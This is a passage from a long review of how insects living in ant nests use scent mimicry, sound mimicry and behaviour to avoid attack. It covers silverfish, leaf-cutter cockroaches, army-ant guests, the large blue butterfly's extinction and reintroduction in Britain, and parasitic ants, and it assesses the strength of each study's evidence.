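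The survey of European silverfish shows how hard it is to separate causes without such an experiment. Parmentier and colleagues put silverfish into small dishes with ants for 15 minutes. In these trials, 96% of the 150 silverfish from species that specialise in harvester ants survived, compared with 60% of 62 generalists and none of seven free-living silverfish. The specialists generally matched their hosts' scent better than the generalists. But they were also bolder and let ants approach them from the front, so the difference in survival could come from scent, behaviour or both.

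Nehring, Dani and colleagues (2016), in *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches and its implications for understanding nestmate recognition*, varied the ants instead of the guest's scent. They worked in Panama with cockroaches of the genus *Attaphila*, which are about three millimetres long and live in the fungus gardens of leaf-cutting ants. They put each of 70 cockroaches in a dish with a piece of fungus garden and workers from the cockroach's own colony, another colony of the same ant species or a different species of leaf-cutting ant.

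Workers rarely attacked cockroaches from their own colony. They were more aggressive towards cockroaches from another colony of their species, and most aggressive towards those from nests of the other species. After 48 hours, 17 of the 22 cockroaches kept with workers from their own colony were still alive, compared with 9 of 23 kept with another colony of the same species and 10 of 25 kept with the other species. Some probably died from conditions in the dishes, because the researchers' statistical model predicts that 34% would die even without attacks.

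The scents fit this pattern. Using scent alone, the researchers matched 81% of the ant and cockroach samples from *Acromyrmex* nests and 87% of those from *Atta* nests to the right colony, whereas random groupings typically gave 48% and 38%. The same kind of cockroach was therefore safer with ants whose scent it shared. This does not prove that scent was the reason, since leaf-cutting ants may also use volatile substances that the analysis missed. It also does not show whether the cockroaches make their scent or acquire it. Measuring their scent again after they had lived for a while with a different host species would help to answer that.

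### Guests with very little scent

Some guests seem to get by with almost no scent. Parmentier and colleagues found only 0.03 micrograms of hydrocarbons per milligram of dry body weight on the silverfish *Atelura formicaria*, less than a two-hundredth of the amount on *N. curtiseta*. These hydrocarbons matched its host's scent poorly, with a similarity of 0.33. Yet the silverfish steals droplets of food as workers pass them from mouth to mouth. It lives with several kinds of ant, and having almost no scent works with any of them.

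Results from the leaf-cutter cockroaches suggest why this might work. Cockroaches from *Acromyrmex* nests tended to have less scent than those from *Atta* nests, though the difference was just short of statistically significant, and workers of both ant species attacked them less. Nehring and colleagues say this fully supports the idea that workers react to compounds that are new to them or more concentrated than in their own colony's scent, but not to missing ones. Constant exposure to the colony's scent may dull the ants' smell receptors to it, so that they notice an increase but not a decrease.

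"Fully supports" is too strong for a comparison between two cockroach species, because they could differ in other ways that affect how ants treat them. The results for the isolated *Malayatelura* also conflict with that conclusion. These silverfish had less of every compound than before and no detectable new ones, yet workers attacked them more. Perhaps a guest is safe if it either matches the colony's scent well or has almost no scent, and the isolated silverfish fell in between. An experiment could test this by varying the amount of scent on a guest while keeping the proportions of the compounds the same.

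### Is a matching scent necessary, or enough?

When researchers reduced the chemical resemblance between the spider *Sicariomorpha maschwitzi*, another guest of *Leptogenys distinguenda*, and its hosts, workers did not attack it and it remained well integrated in the colony. Von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts*, contrast this with the silverfish, which needs its scent to avoid attack by the same ant species. The difference therefore probably lies in the guests, perhaps in how they move or feel to the touch.

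Most guests of red wood ants don't mimic their hosts' scent either, possibly because the large mounds offer plenty of places to hide. One such guest is *Lepisma saccharinum*, a silverfish that usually lives in houses. Parmentier and colleagues studied a population that had lived in red wood ant nests in Belgium for at least three years. These silverfish kept their own scent, which had a similarity of only 0.25 to the ants', and strongly avoided contact with them.

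It is harder to establish whether chemical mimicry is enough. *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles* compared two groups of beetles from one colony of the army ant *Eciton burchellii*. The specialists look like ants and live with a single host species. The generalists, of the genus *Tetradonia*, look like ordinary rove beetles and hunt ants of several species. In one-minute tests, the 46 specialists averaged 37 contacts with workers and often groomed them. The 14 generalists averaged only 3.5 contacts and mostly hid.

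The specialists smelled much more like the host than the generalists did. Their scents were statistically indistinguishable from those of the colony's larvae, while the generalists' scents were weaker and more variable. Yet workers attacked neither group during the tests, although they attacked workers of a related army ant, *Eciton hamatum*, about six times a minute.

Overall similarity does not explain this result. The published average shares give a similarity of about 0.83 between medium-sized workers of the two ant species. The two *Tetradonia* species score only about 0.62 and 0.71, even though the ants left them alone. Workers may respond to a few particular compounds, or the beetles' small amount of scent and habit of hiding may have protected them. Altering the specialists' scent would show whether they depend on it, but researchers cannot isolate them as they did the silverfish,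 because the specialists die within a few days of leaving the ants.

The 2021 study looked at many more guests. von Beeren and colleagues tested 314 guests of 29 species, each with workers from its own army-ant colony, and recorded aggression, body size, body shape and scent. Their data include the beetle tests from the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent. Workers attacked in only 5% of 18,036 contacts and killed no guests. Across all the guests, the researchers found no clear relationship between similarity of scent and aggression. A few of their results show why:

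| Guest | Median similarity to host's scent | Mean dry weight (mg) | Mean share of contacts that were aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ecitophya*, ant-shaped beetles | 0.94 | 1.3 | 0% |
| *Vatesus*, adult teardrop-shaped beetles | 0.93 | 2.4–4.7 | 15–19% |
| *Proxenobius*, ordinary-looking rove beetles | 0.92 | 4.5 | 11% |
| *Vatesus* larvae | 0.36 | 1.2–2.2 | 0–1% |
| *Ecitophora*, tiny flies | 0.35 | 0.03–0.09 | 0–5% |
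| *Myrmedonota*, small rove beetles | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0% |

(The ranges cover the averages for different species in the same genus.)

Body size predicted attacks better. Workers attacked only 5 of the 55 guests that weighed less than 0.3 milligrams, but 40 of the 51 that weighed more than 3 milligrams. However, they rarely attacked *Vatesus* larvae, which are fairly large. These larvae carry very little scent, which may make them chemically insignificant, and their long bristles may also protect them.

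Body shape also predicted aggression, but most of the shapes belonged to groups of closely related species, which share many other traits. Behaviour is another possible explanation, since adult *Vatesus* beetles dart away when ants touch them, as prey or intruders would, and this could provoke the attacks. Among ordinary-looking rove beetles, a closer match in scent went with fewer attacks, as expected. Among guests with armoured or teardrop-shaped bodies, a closer match went with more attacks, and the researchers have no evidence to explain why.

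Scent may still be important despite these results. All the guests had already entered a colony and had time to pick up its scent, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a guest first arrives. A guest can also have a high Bray-Curtis similarity to its hosts and still differ in the few compounds that workers check. The evidence that a good match is not enough is therefore weaker than the evidence that some guests can do without one. Together, the studies suggest that scent is one cue among several and that some guests depend on it much more than others.

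In *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis*, Zemeitat, Coquilleau and colleagues (2025) tested the scent of *Jalmenus evagoras* caterpillars separately from the caterpillars themselves. The caterpillars of this Australian butterfly give the ant *Iridomyrmex mayri* sugary food in return for protection. A newly hatched caterpillar cannot already have the local colony's scent, because its mother may have grown up with a different colony.

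The researchers soaked strips of filter paper in extracts from caterpillars or ants, then offered each strip to eight workers for eight minutes, using workers from ten colonies. The workers bit strips more often when the extract came from ants of another colony or from caterpillars that another colony had tended. They dragged strips with the scent of their own colony's caterpillars more than any others, perhaps to protect them, since workers in the wild carry young caterpillars away from danger. The ants could therefore tell caterpillars from ants, and familiar scents from unfamiliar ones, by chemical cues alone.

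In 52 trials with live caterpillars, workers from eight trees showed no clear preference for familiar ones. They bit unfamiliar caterpillars slightly more often, but the difference was statistically borderline and disappeared in follow-up tests. Zemeitat and colleagues conclude that the ants also use other cues, such as touch, sight or vibration.

The comparison between paper and caterpillars is not exact. The extracts came from caterpillars in the fifth stage of growth, while the live ones were in the second and fourth, partly because very small caterpillars yield too little scent to extract. The fourth and fifth stages look alike and attract similar numbers of ants, so the mismatch in stages probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the paper and caterpillar results. The meaning of biting is also uncertain, because workers bit fourth-stage caterpillars far more than second-stage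 ones, even though older caterpillars provide more food and attract more guards. Fourth-stage caterpillars also produce vibrations, which scented paper cannot reproduce.

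## Playback experiments and field counts: the large blue butterflies

Researchers have recorded the sounds of caterpillars from another group of butterflies, the genus *Phengaris*, and played them to ants to test sound separately from scent and touch. *Phengaris* caterpillars spend most of their lives in the nests of *Myrmica*, a genus of red ants. Ecologists have also followed one species in Britain since the 1970s, through its extinction and return, which provides evidence about what happens to a guest after its hosts accept it.

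Many papers use the older name *Maculinea*. The large blue proper is *P. arion*, and the Alcon blue is *P. alcon*. Some taxonomists treat a third, *P. rebeli*, as a form of the Alcon blue that lives in drier places.

### From food plant to ant nest

The female lays her eggs on one kind of plant, such as thyme for the large blue and gentians for the Alcon blue. The caterpillar feeds there for 10 to 15 days. In its fourth and final stage it drops to the ground and waits for a *Myrmica* worker to find it and carry it home. It stays in the nest for 11 or 23 months, because in many populations some caterpillars develop in one year and others in two. It pupates there, and the adult leaves to mate and lay eggs.

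The large blue gains more than 98% of its final weight underground by eating ant brood, according to *Rapid selection for increased dispersal rates by the endangered butterfly Phengaris (Maculinea)* (Simcox, Meredith and Thomas, 2024).

The caterpillar can't look for a nest itself, so its survival depends heavily on where its mother laid the egg. At a few British sites, large blues lay on marjoram instead of thyme, and they favour plants that give off a lot of carvacrol, a pungent compound. Marjoram produces more carvacrol when *Myrmica* ants disturb its roots, and these ants tolerate it better than other ants do. A female that follows the smell will probably lay near a *Myrmica* nest, though not necessarily one of the right species.

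### Eating the brood or taking food from workers

The large blue and *P. teleius* prey on ant larvae. Worker ants feed the "cuckoo" species, the Alcon blue and *P. rebeli*, mostly mouth to mouth, often while the ants' own larvae starve. Researchers disagree about *P. nausithous*, which may use both strategies. The group's family tree suggests that the cuckoo species evolved from predatory ancestors.

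A single ant colony can support more cuckoo caterpillars than predatory ones, according to *A Unique Population in a Unique Area*, a study of the Alcon blue in Poland's Białowieża Forest. A likely reason is that a predator uses up the brood it depends on, while a cuckoo takes a share of the food that foragers keep bringing in. *Myrmica* colonies are small, with 200 to 500 workers on average, so the brood doesn't last long.

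Crowding also affects the two kinds differently. Predatory caterpillars all eat from the same shrinking supply of brood, so if there are too many, most or all can starve. Ecologists call this scramble competition. Cuckoo caterpillars compete for the workers' attention, and the winners get enough food to survive even when the losers die, which is called contest competition.

### Adoption is easier than survival

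Workers of any *Myrmica* species will pick up a *Phengaris* caterpillar, even though its scent may match one species best. Toshiharu Akino and colleagues reported in 1999 that the surface scent of *P. rebeli* caterpillars is closer to that of their host, *Myrmica schencki*, than to that of other *Myrmica* species.

The ecologist Jeremy Thomas studied the large blue on Dartmoor, in south-west England, in the 1970s. According to the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, a British research institute, he followed more than 1,300 eggs and found that most of the deaths took place in ant nests. Four species of *Myrmica* lived there and all of them adopted the caterpillars, but the caterpillars survived only with *Myrmica sabuleti*. The other three species soon recognised the mimics and killed them.

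A rough resemblance to *Myrmica* seems to be enough for adoption, but living in the nest for months requires a closer one. Nash, Als and colleagues (2008), in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly*, found support for this in the Alcon blue. The more closely the caterpillars' surface chemistry matched that of two host species, the more easily the butterfly exploited the ants' colonies. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the silverfish experiment in which von Beeren and colleagues removed the guests' scent, but the two results agree.

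### Playing sounds to workers

A *Myrmica* ant makes sounds by moving her abdomen so that a spike near the waist rubs against a finely ridged plate. Other ants feel the vibrations through the ground. Biologists still dispute whether ants can also hear sound through the air at very short range. *Phengaris* pupae have a toothed organ that works in a similar way. The caterpillars probably call by contracting their muscles to squeeze air through their breathing tubes.

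Philip DeVries and colleagues recorded the caterpillars of four *Phengaris* species and found that their calls resembled those of *Myrmica* workers in pulse rate and frequency range. The calls matched the genus in general rather than each butterfly's own host species. *Myrmica* larvae are mute, so the caterpillars could not have been imitating the larvae they live among. But the researchers recorded only distressed workers and caterpillars, and did not play the sounds back to ants.

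In 2009, Francesca Barbero, an entomologist at the University of Turin, and colleagues recorded undisturbed queens and workers of *Myrmica schencki* and found that the queens made a distinctive sound. They then played the recordings through a speaker to groups of workers in the laboratory. Workers gathered at the speaker and touched it with their antennae when they heard either queen or worker sounds. When they heard queen sounds, many more also stood on guard on the speaker, in the posture that *Myrmica* workers adopt to protect something valuable to the colony.

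Barbero and colleagues also recorded *P. rebeli* caterpillars and pupae, whose sounds were closer to the queen's than to the workers'. Workers responded to the caterpillar sounds with the same benevolent behaviour as to their own queen's sounds.

This result helps explain why the ants treat the caterpillars so well. When something disturbs a colony, workers rescue *P. rebeli* caterpillars before their own brood, and when food is short they feed the caterpillars first. A caterpillar that smells like ant brood should get the same care as the brood, but not better care. Begging doesn't seem to explain the better care either. *The Pied Piper*, a study of sounds made by the parasitic beetle *Paussus favieri*, adds that caterpillars mostly lie still in the brood chambers and need the same food and care for their whole stay. Sounding like a queen suits that way of life. The adult beetle has a harder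 task because it has to enter the nest, move about and find places to lay eggs. Biologists have since reported similar sound mimicry in a parasitic ant.

Recordings alone could not have established any of this. Two animals may sound alike because they are about the same size or because the same soil filters their vibrations. A call could also be meant for something other than ants, since caterpillars that have no dealings with ants call too. A speaker lacks a caterpillar's scent and feel, so when workers guard it, the sound must be the cause.

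Playback doesn't show how much a live caterpillar depends on its calls, though. A silent caterpillar with the right scent might still get most of the same care. Testing this would require silencing some caterpillars and comparing how often workers rescued and fed them and others that could still call.

### The rhythm of the calls

De Gregorio, Sondej and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythmic Signaling of Ants and Butterflies With Varying Degrees of Myrmecophily*, asked whether caterpillars that depend more on ants also call with a more ant-like rhythm. They analysed recordings of 23 ants from two genera, *Myrmica* and *Tetramorium*, and 33 caterpillars from nine butterfly species, all collected in northern Italy between 2012 and 2014. Each insect spent 20 minutes on a sensitive microphone in a soundproofed box, without being prodded or threatened to make it call.

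The calls consist of short pulses in groups called trains. To describe the rhythm, the researchers took the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next, and compared each interval with the one after it:

r = t₁ / (t₁ + t₂)

If both intervals last 20 milliseconds, r is 0.5 and the beat is even, like a metronome's. If the first lasts 20 and the second 40, r is 0.33, and in the reverse order it is 0.67. The researchers call a tendency towards these last two values "double meter". To test for it, they checked whether ratios fell near 0.33 and 0.67 more often than in the neighbouring ranges.

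| Dependence on ants | Animals recorded | Ratios analysed | Tempo within trains, compared with ants | Pauses between trains, compared with ants | Double meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants themselves | 23 | 13,544 | – | – | Yes |
| High | 8 | 5,404 | No clear difference | Longer | Yes |
| Medium | 10 | 15,416 | Slower | No clear difference | Not detected |
| Low | 10 | 11,143 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not detected |
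| None | 5 | 964 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not detected |

De Gregorio and colleagues predicted that the more dependent caterpillars would be closer to ants in tempo, pauses and rhythmic pattern, and would keep a steadier beat. Only the prediction about pattern was correct. Caterpillars with no ties to ants matched the ants' tempo about as well as the most dependent ones did, and the most dependent group had the least ant-like pauses. Every group of caterpillars kept a steadier beat than the ants. The researchers conclude that the timing of the calls does not follow "a strict continuum".

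The double-meter result for highly dependent caterpillars comes almost entirely from five Alcon blues. They supplied 97% of the group's ratios, and three caterpillars of another species, *Plebejus argus*, supplied the rest. Ancestry could also matter, because the two species with no ties to ants belong to a different subfamily from the other seven. The low-dependence group may have a weaker version of the same pattern. Its ratios were about 1.3 times as dense near 0.33 as in the neighbouring ranges, compared with 1.4 times for ants and 1.5 times for the highly dependent group, but the low-dependence figure just missed statistical significance.

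The researchers did not play any of these rhythms to ants, but the University of Warwick, where De Gregorio works, announced that caterpillars use timed rhythms "to attract and appease their ant hosts". Konrad Fiedler, an entomologist who was not involved, said in a New York Times report carried by Telegraph India that "rhythm and speed are integral parts of code breaking". That may be true of rhythm, but the results for speed don't support it. Researchers could test the role of rhythm by playing workers the same caterpillar pulses twice, once with natural spacing and once with equal intervals.

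De Gregorio and colleagues suggest that the Alcon blue pauses for longer because calling takes energy and might help parasitic wasps find a caterpillar inside the nest. If so, sounding exactly like the host may not be safest for the guest.

### Why one host resists and another does not

Workers that reject caterpillars save their colony's brood, so hosts should evolve to smell different from their parasite, and the parasite should evolve to match their scent. Nash and colleagues looked for this coevolution in Denmark, where the Alcon blue has two main hosts, *Myrmica rubra* and *Myrmica ruginodis*. The geographical pattern of scents suggested a continuing arms race with *M. rubra* but not with *M. ruginodis*.

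Their explanation is about how the ants breed. Populations of *M. rubra* differ genetically, which means they exchange few genes. If a colony's scent changes in a way that helps it detect caterpillars, the change can spread locally and persist. Queens of *M. ruginodis* disperse more widely and often mate with males from distant places without Alcon blues. As National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* explains, genes from these unaffected populations quickly dilute any new resistance. CORDIS's *Study observes coevolutionary arms race between caterpillar and ants*, a European Union summary, describes the level of parasitism in *M. ruginodis* as fairly constant.

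David Nash, who led the research, thinks that the butterfly switches to *M. ruginodis* wherever *M. rubra* has become too resistant. In at least one place he found *M. rubra* with a very different scent and no Alcon blues. He believes these ants descend from hosts that became so resistant that the butterfly had to abandon them.

Isolated populations drift apart in many traits by chance, so the scent of *M. rubra* would probably vary from place to place even if the butterfly had never existed. Nash (2008) similarly warned in a separate commentary that patterns like these can arise without coevolution. The link between scent match and exploitation makes an arms race more plausible, since it shows that a difference in scent would benefit the ants. Stronger evidence would come from following the same populations for decades to see whether the ants' scent moves away from the butterfly's and the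 butterfly's then follows.

A second host protects a butterfly when the first becomes resistant or scarce. *Patterns of host use by brood parasitic Maculinea butterflies across Europe* combines published records with new ones from more than 100 sites. All but one of the *Myrmica* species living at these sites have been recorded as hosts. Sharing and switching hosts are both fairly common, but at many sites the butterflies specialise in one ant species, as the large blue did in Britain.

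### How Britain lost the large blue

The large blue had been declining in Britain for more than a century before it died out there in 1979, according to National Geographic's *How research saved the Large Blue butterfly*. At first, people blamed butterfly collectors. In 2009, Scientific American's *Lessons learned from a beloved blue butterfly's resurgence* still listed "over-eager collectors" among the causes, along with habitat damage.

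Each year from 1972 to 1978, Thomas measured births and deaths at every stage of the life cycle on the last site. In the Royal Entomological Society's *Fifty Years' Research on the Large Blue Butterfly* (2026), he recalls that fewer than 40 adults were left by 1976. His early results showed that the decisive losses came while the caterpillars were living with ants, that the caterpillars needed *M. sabuleti*, and that this ant did well only in very short turf.

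Turf height matters because it largely determines how warm the ground is, and each of the four *Myrmica* species on Dartmoor prospered at a different temperature. When farmers changed how they grazed these slopes, the grass grew taller and shaded the soil. The British Ecological Society's *Return of the Large Blue butterfly* describes how the ground then cooled and the host ants dwindled. Other *Myrmica* species could still live there and picked up caterpillars, which died in their nests. The hillside would have looked suitable, with thyme in flower and plenty of red ants.

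The differences in turf height are only a few centimetres. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants* reports that, at sites where *P. rebeli* lives, the grass averaged 3.4 centimetres high around nests of *M. schencki*, 7.8 around *M. lobicornis* and 10.5 around *M. scabrinodis*. The right height also depends on the place. At the southern sites *M. sabuleti* lived in turf as short as that around *M. schencki*, but at Col di Tenda, in the Alps, it lived in taller grass. A manager who copied the turf height from one region to another could favour the wrong ant.

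Nothing suggests that *M. sabuleti* had become better at detecting the caterpillars. Thomas photographed one of these ants adopting a caterpillar on Dartmoor in July 1976, three years before the butterfly disappeared. The large blue's mimicry still worked, but too few host ants were left.

### The return

Conservationists tested this explanation by restoring the turf and bringing in butterflies from Sweden. They first took large blues from the island of Öland to Devon in 1983. According to the Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Large Blue Butterfly*, adults were flying freely in south-west England again by 1985. Conservationists then introduced 281 caterpillars to Green Down in Somerset in 1992. Every large blue now in Britain descends from those caterpillars, so the Devon butterflies apparently have no surviving descendants.

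By 2008 there were 30% more colonies than in the 1950s. Simcox and colleagues reported in 2024 that managers had restored suitable habitat at more than 50 sites, and that the two largest populations had about 9,000 adults each. They define the best habitat as grassland where more than 68% of the food plants grow within reach of healthy *M. sabuleti* colonies. A caterpillar can't choose which ants adopt it, so this percentage is roughly the largest share of caterpillars that could survive.

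The recovery is good evidence that the loss of host ants caused the extinction, but restoring a hillside changes more than its ants. Differences between restored sites provide further evidence. In *Densities of the endangered large blue butterfly Phengaris arion vary by 100-fold*, Thomas and Simcox compared 19 sites, some over as many as 33 generations. The best site supported 129 times as many butterflies per square metre as the worst. Their model included seven measures of birth and survival. The three that explained these densities all concerned *M. sabuleti*, and the number of host nests per square metre gave the closest match. The data published with the study in March 2025 also include how much of each site the ant occupied and the average weight of the ants. Weather, including droughts, caused year-to-year changes at least ten times smaller than the differences between sites.

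Thomas, Simcox and Clarke (2009), in *Successful conservation of a threatened Maculinea butterfly*, had already concluded that the large blue was more specialised than anyone had recognised, because it was adapted to a single ant species with a narrow niche. This specialisation also limits how far a successful population can grow. Butterflies on newly colonised sites multiplied more than sixfold in their first three generations, but numbers in old colonies stay roughly level because the ants keep taking in caterpillars even when their nests are overcrowded, and most of the extra caterpillars starve.

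The butterflies also have trouble reaching new hosts when a site deteriorates. Simcox and colleagues recorded 43 cases of females laying eggs on a restored site that had been empty, and only one of these sites was more than four kilometres from the nearest known colony. The rate of spread roughly doubled, from 131 metres a year before 2005 to 258 metres a year afterwards. The researchers attribute the increase to the evolution of stronger dispersal within 10 to 12 generations, but they still recommend moving caterpillars by hand to any restored site more than two kilometres from a colony.

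Large blues elsewhere in Europe have mostly fared worse, with losses of more than 90% between 1990 and 2010. Denmark had over 50 colonies in the 1920s. Simcox and Meredith, who visited in 2025 to help save the butterfly there, write that only one small colony survives, on a nature reserve.

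## Ants that exploit other ants, and what family trees and fossils show

Large blue caterpillars have to imitate an animal quite unlike themselves, but parasitic ants already have much in common with their hosts. The parasites' ancestors lived in colonies of their own and passed on the glands, scents and sounds that ants use with one another. Parasitic ants exploit other ants in four main ways.

| Way of life | Fate of the host queen | Parasite's own workers | Example |
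|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a queen | Dies | Gradually replace the host's workers | *Lasius umbratus* |
| Brood raiding | Dies in the colony where the raider queen settles | Raid other nests, while captives do most of the other work | *Polyergus breviceps* |
| Inquilinism | Often survives and keeps laying eggs | Usually none | *Myrmica karavajevi* |
| Guest ants | Survives | Live in the host's nest and raise their own brood | *Megalomyrmex symmetochus* |

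Older texts call the brood raiders slave-making ants and their captives slaves.

### A queen that gets the host queen killed

A young queen that takes over a colony has to get past the workers and then get rid of their mother, the host queen. Some parasitic queens throttle the host queen or bite off her head, but for most species biologists don't know how the host queen dies. In 2025 Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka described two *Lasius* species whose queens make the host workers kill their own mother.

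Hobbyists made the observations. Shimada, who keeps ants at home, described one takeover on his blog in 2021, and Tanaka used the same methods to watch a second species. Takasuka, a Kyushu University biologist who studies wasps that parasitise spiders, found the post three years later. He says in a Myrmecological News Blog interview, *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026), that he did none of the experiments himself and wrote the paper so that the discovery would not be lost.

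The observers kept the parasitic queen overnight with a few host workers and cocoons so that she picked up the colony's scent. Then they let her into a captive colony, where she sprayed abdominal fluid on the host queen. According to Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025), a *Lasius orientalis* queen sprayed a *Lasius flavus* queen about 15 times in 20 hours. The workers slowly became agitated, attacked their mother and killed her after four days. A *Lasius umbratus* queen in a *Lasius japonicus* colony needed only two sprays, and the workers attacked at once. In both cases, the workers then accepted the parasite and cared for her eggs.

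The researchers suggest that the fluid is formic acid, which many ants spray in defence and also recognise as a sign of danger. Workers that find their queen covered in it may treat her as a threat. This would explain the attack, but the fluid's identity is unconfirmed. Applying formic acid to one host queen and water to another, with no parasite in either nest, would show whether the acid alone is enough to provoke an attack.

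The workers lose a great deal by killing their mother, since she produced the colony's new sisters. Takasuka told Science News, in *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*, that he knew of no earlier case in which a third party benefits when offspring kill their mother. Jessica Purcell, an entomologist who was not involved in the research, said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that she was struck by the use of a chemical to make the workers kill her.

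In these trials the keepers arranged the parasite's disguise, but a wild queen has to get her own. *Polyrhachis lamellidens*, which takes over colonies of the carpenter ant *Camponotus japonicus*, is one example. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* describes how the newly mated queen finds a host worker outside the nest, climbs on her and rubs her whole body. Biologists regard this as preparation for entering the colony, where the parasite kills the host queen.

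### Raiders and their captives

Raiders eat some of the pupae they bring home and let others develop. Workers learn their colony's scent just after they emerge, so these captives treat the raiders as nestmates, feed them and nurse their brood. The raiders do not need to match the scent of the nest they robbed, because the captives never learned it.

Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition*, compared captive and free-living workers of the ant *Formica altipetens*. The captive groups varied more in their genes and scent, probably because *Polyergus breviceps* takes pupae from several neighbouring colonies each season. Many of these captives would probably have fought each other if they had grown up in their original colonies.

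Captives do not always serve the raiders' interests. The North American raider *Temnothorax americanus*, called *Protomognathus americanus* in older papers, takes brood from other *Temnothorax* species. The captive workers feed the raider's larvae but kill many of its pupae, by tearing them apart or carrying them out of the nest to die. Biologists have called this "slave rebellion", though nothing suggests that the ants understand their situation.

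It is hard to see how natural selection could favour the killing. A captive rarely has offspring of her own, and her mother's colony is elsewhere, so she cannot gain by making room for her own brood. One proposal is that she helps relatives. A raider colony that loses its pupae produces fewer workers and probably raids less, which could spare her sisters in free nests nearby. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule states when selection favours such behaviour:

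r × b > c

Here r is how closely the captive is related to the ants that benefit, b is how much they gain in offspring, and c is how much she and her closer relatives lose. A captive has little to lose, so c is probably small. The killing could then be worthwhile even if it helps only distant relatives, provided enough of them live within the raiders' range. The explanation fails if raiders mostly rob nests unrelated to their captives.

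The killing may instead be a by-product of ordinary brood care. Free workers also destroy brood that seems foreign or unhealthy. The raider's larvae may have too little scent to give them away, while its pupae may smell more distinctive. Under this explanation, selection shaped the behaviour in free colonies, so it need not benefit the captives' relatives. Finding related nests nearby would show that the killing could benefit kin, but not that it evolved for that reason. A better test would compare host populations that have long suffered raids with populations that never have. If captives from both kill foreign pupae equally often, raiding probably didn't produce the habit.

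Raiders also differ in how much damage they do. *Temnothorax americanus* seems to harm the colonies it raids less than *Temnothorax duloticus*, a less common species that raids the same group of hosts. One explanation is that a raider can raid its victims again if it leaves them able to recover. But killing by captives could produce a similar pattern by keeping raider colonies small, so the host's survival alone doesn't prove that the raider evolved restraint.

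### An inquiline treated like a queen

*Myrmica karavajevi* has no workers. Its queens live alongside the host queen in the nests of other *Myrmica* ants, most often *Myrmica scabrinodis*, and the host workers raise the parasite's young. The species is very rare. More than 80 years after its discovery, biologists had found it at fewer than 30 places in Europe.

For *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (2021), Casacci, Barbero and colleagues collected infested colonies in Kraków, Poland, and tested how the host workers treat the parasite. Francesca Barbero had earlier played the sounds of *Phengaris rebeli* caterpillars to ants.

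To test which brood the workers valued most, the researchers put nine workers in a small chamber with three host worker pupae, three host queen pupae and three parasite queen pupae. After ten minutes in the dark, they shone a bright lamp on the chamber, and the workers carried the pupae to a dark chamber next door. Over nine trials with three colonies, the workers rescued the parasite queen pupae first, then the host queen pupae, and the host worker pupae last.

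The workers' preference for parasite pupae over host queen pupae appeared in the order of rescue, but the time they took to rescue the two kinds did not differ significantly. The worker pupae had also already hardened, while both kinds of queen pupae were still white and soft, so the workers may have rescued the worker pupae last partly because they were older. The safer conclusion is that the workers rescued the parasite's pupae at least as readily as the host's most valuable brood.

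The scent match between parasite and host queens was also imperfect, although the paper's abstract calls it perfect. Both carried the same 45 hydrocarbons, but in somewhat different amounts. A statistical program sorted most of the queens correctly by scent, misclassifying 27% of parasite queens as hosts and 8% of host queens as parasites, though a worker may not be able to tell them apart.

The parasites' scent was no closer to that of queens in their own nest than to that of host queens from other nests, which suggests that they make a general *M. scabrinodis* queen scent rather than acquire it from their nestmates. With only seven parasite queens, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Casacci and colleagues also argue that a parasite queen carries too much hydrocarbon to have picked it up by contact, because she has about half the surface area of a host queen but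 a similar amount per square millimetre. This argument is weaker, because half the surface at the same density requires only about half the total. The best test would have been to isolate the parasites and measure their scent again, but the researchers had too few of them.

Particular compounds may also help the parasite. In an earlier study of the same host, workers infected with a fungus had more of two straight-chain hydrocarbons than healthy workers, and their nestmates attacked them less. One of these compounds makes up about 16% of the parasite queens' scent and 30% of the males'. If it calms workers, a parasite could do well even if its overall scent matched the host's imperfectly. This might also help explain why von Beeren and colleagues found no clear link between overall similarity and attacks among army-ant guests.

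The researchers then recorded the sounds of host queens, host workers and parasite queens. The parasite queens' sounds differed measurably from those of both host castes, but were closer to the host queens'. In the playback trials, each group of ten workers heard only a host queen, a host worker, a parasite queen or white noise. The workers approached the speaker, touched it with their antennae and stayed on it most often when it played either kind of queen, and the researchers found no difference between their responses to the two.

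The playback shows that the parasite's sound is enough to attract workers, but nobody has followed *M. karavajevi* closely enough in the nest to know whether workers treat a live parasite queen like their own.

### A guest ant that is useful in an emergency

*Megalomyrmex symmetochus* relies much less on deception. It lives in Panama in the nests of *Sericomyrmex amabilis*, an ant that farms fungus for food and has no working sting. A young guest queen enters while the host colony is still small, and the two colonies grow up together. The guests eat the hosts' fungus and brood. They also chew the wings off the hosts' young queens, which then cannot leave to found new colonies.

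Host colonies are better off with these guests when a third ant, *Gnamptogenys hartmani*, attacks. It raids fungus-farming ants, drives them out and eats the garden and any brood left behind. A few raiders are enough to make a host colony panic and flee. In *Chemically armed mercenary ants protect fungus-farming societies*, Adams, Liberti and colleagues (2013) staged fights between single ants and then between groups to test what happens when guests are present.

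Yong (2013), in *Mercenary Ants Protect Farmers With Chemical Weapons*, reports that two guests could overpower a raider, while it took at least eight hosts to do the same. A pair of raiders killed an average of 70% of the hosts in a nest without guests, but only 10% in a nest with six. The guests sting and also release venom into the air. This kills some raiders and confuses others, which then attack one another.

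Guests also make an attack less likely. When offered two nests behind wire mesh, raiders more often chose the one without guests. The mesh prevented contact, and Adams and colleagues found that the guests' odour was enough to stop scouts from recruiting other raiders.

Whether guests help or harm a colony therefore depends on how often raiders come. Suppose that guests cost a colony a share c of its yearly output, that a raid comes with probability p in a given year, and that output falls in proportion to the workers killed. The guests are then worth their cost if

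p × (0.70 − 0.10) > c

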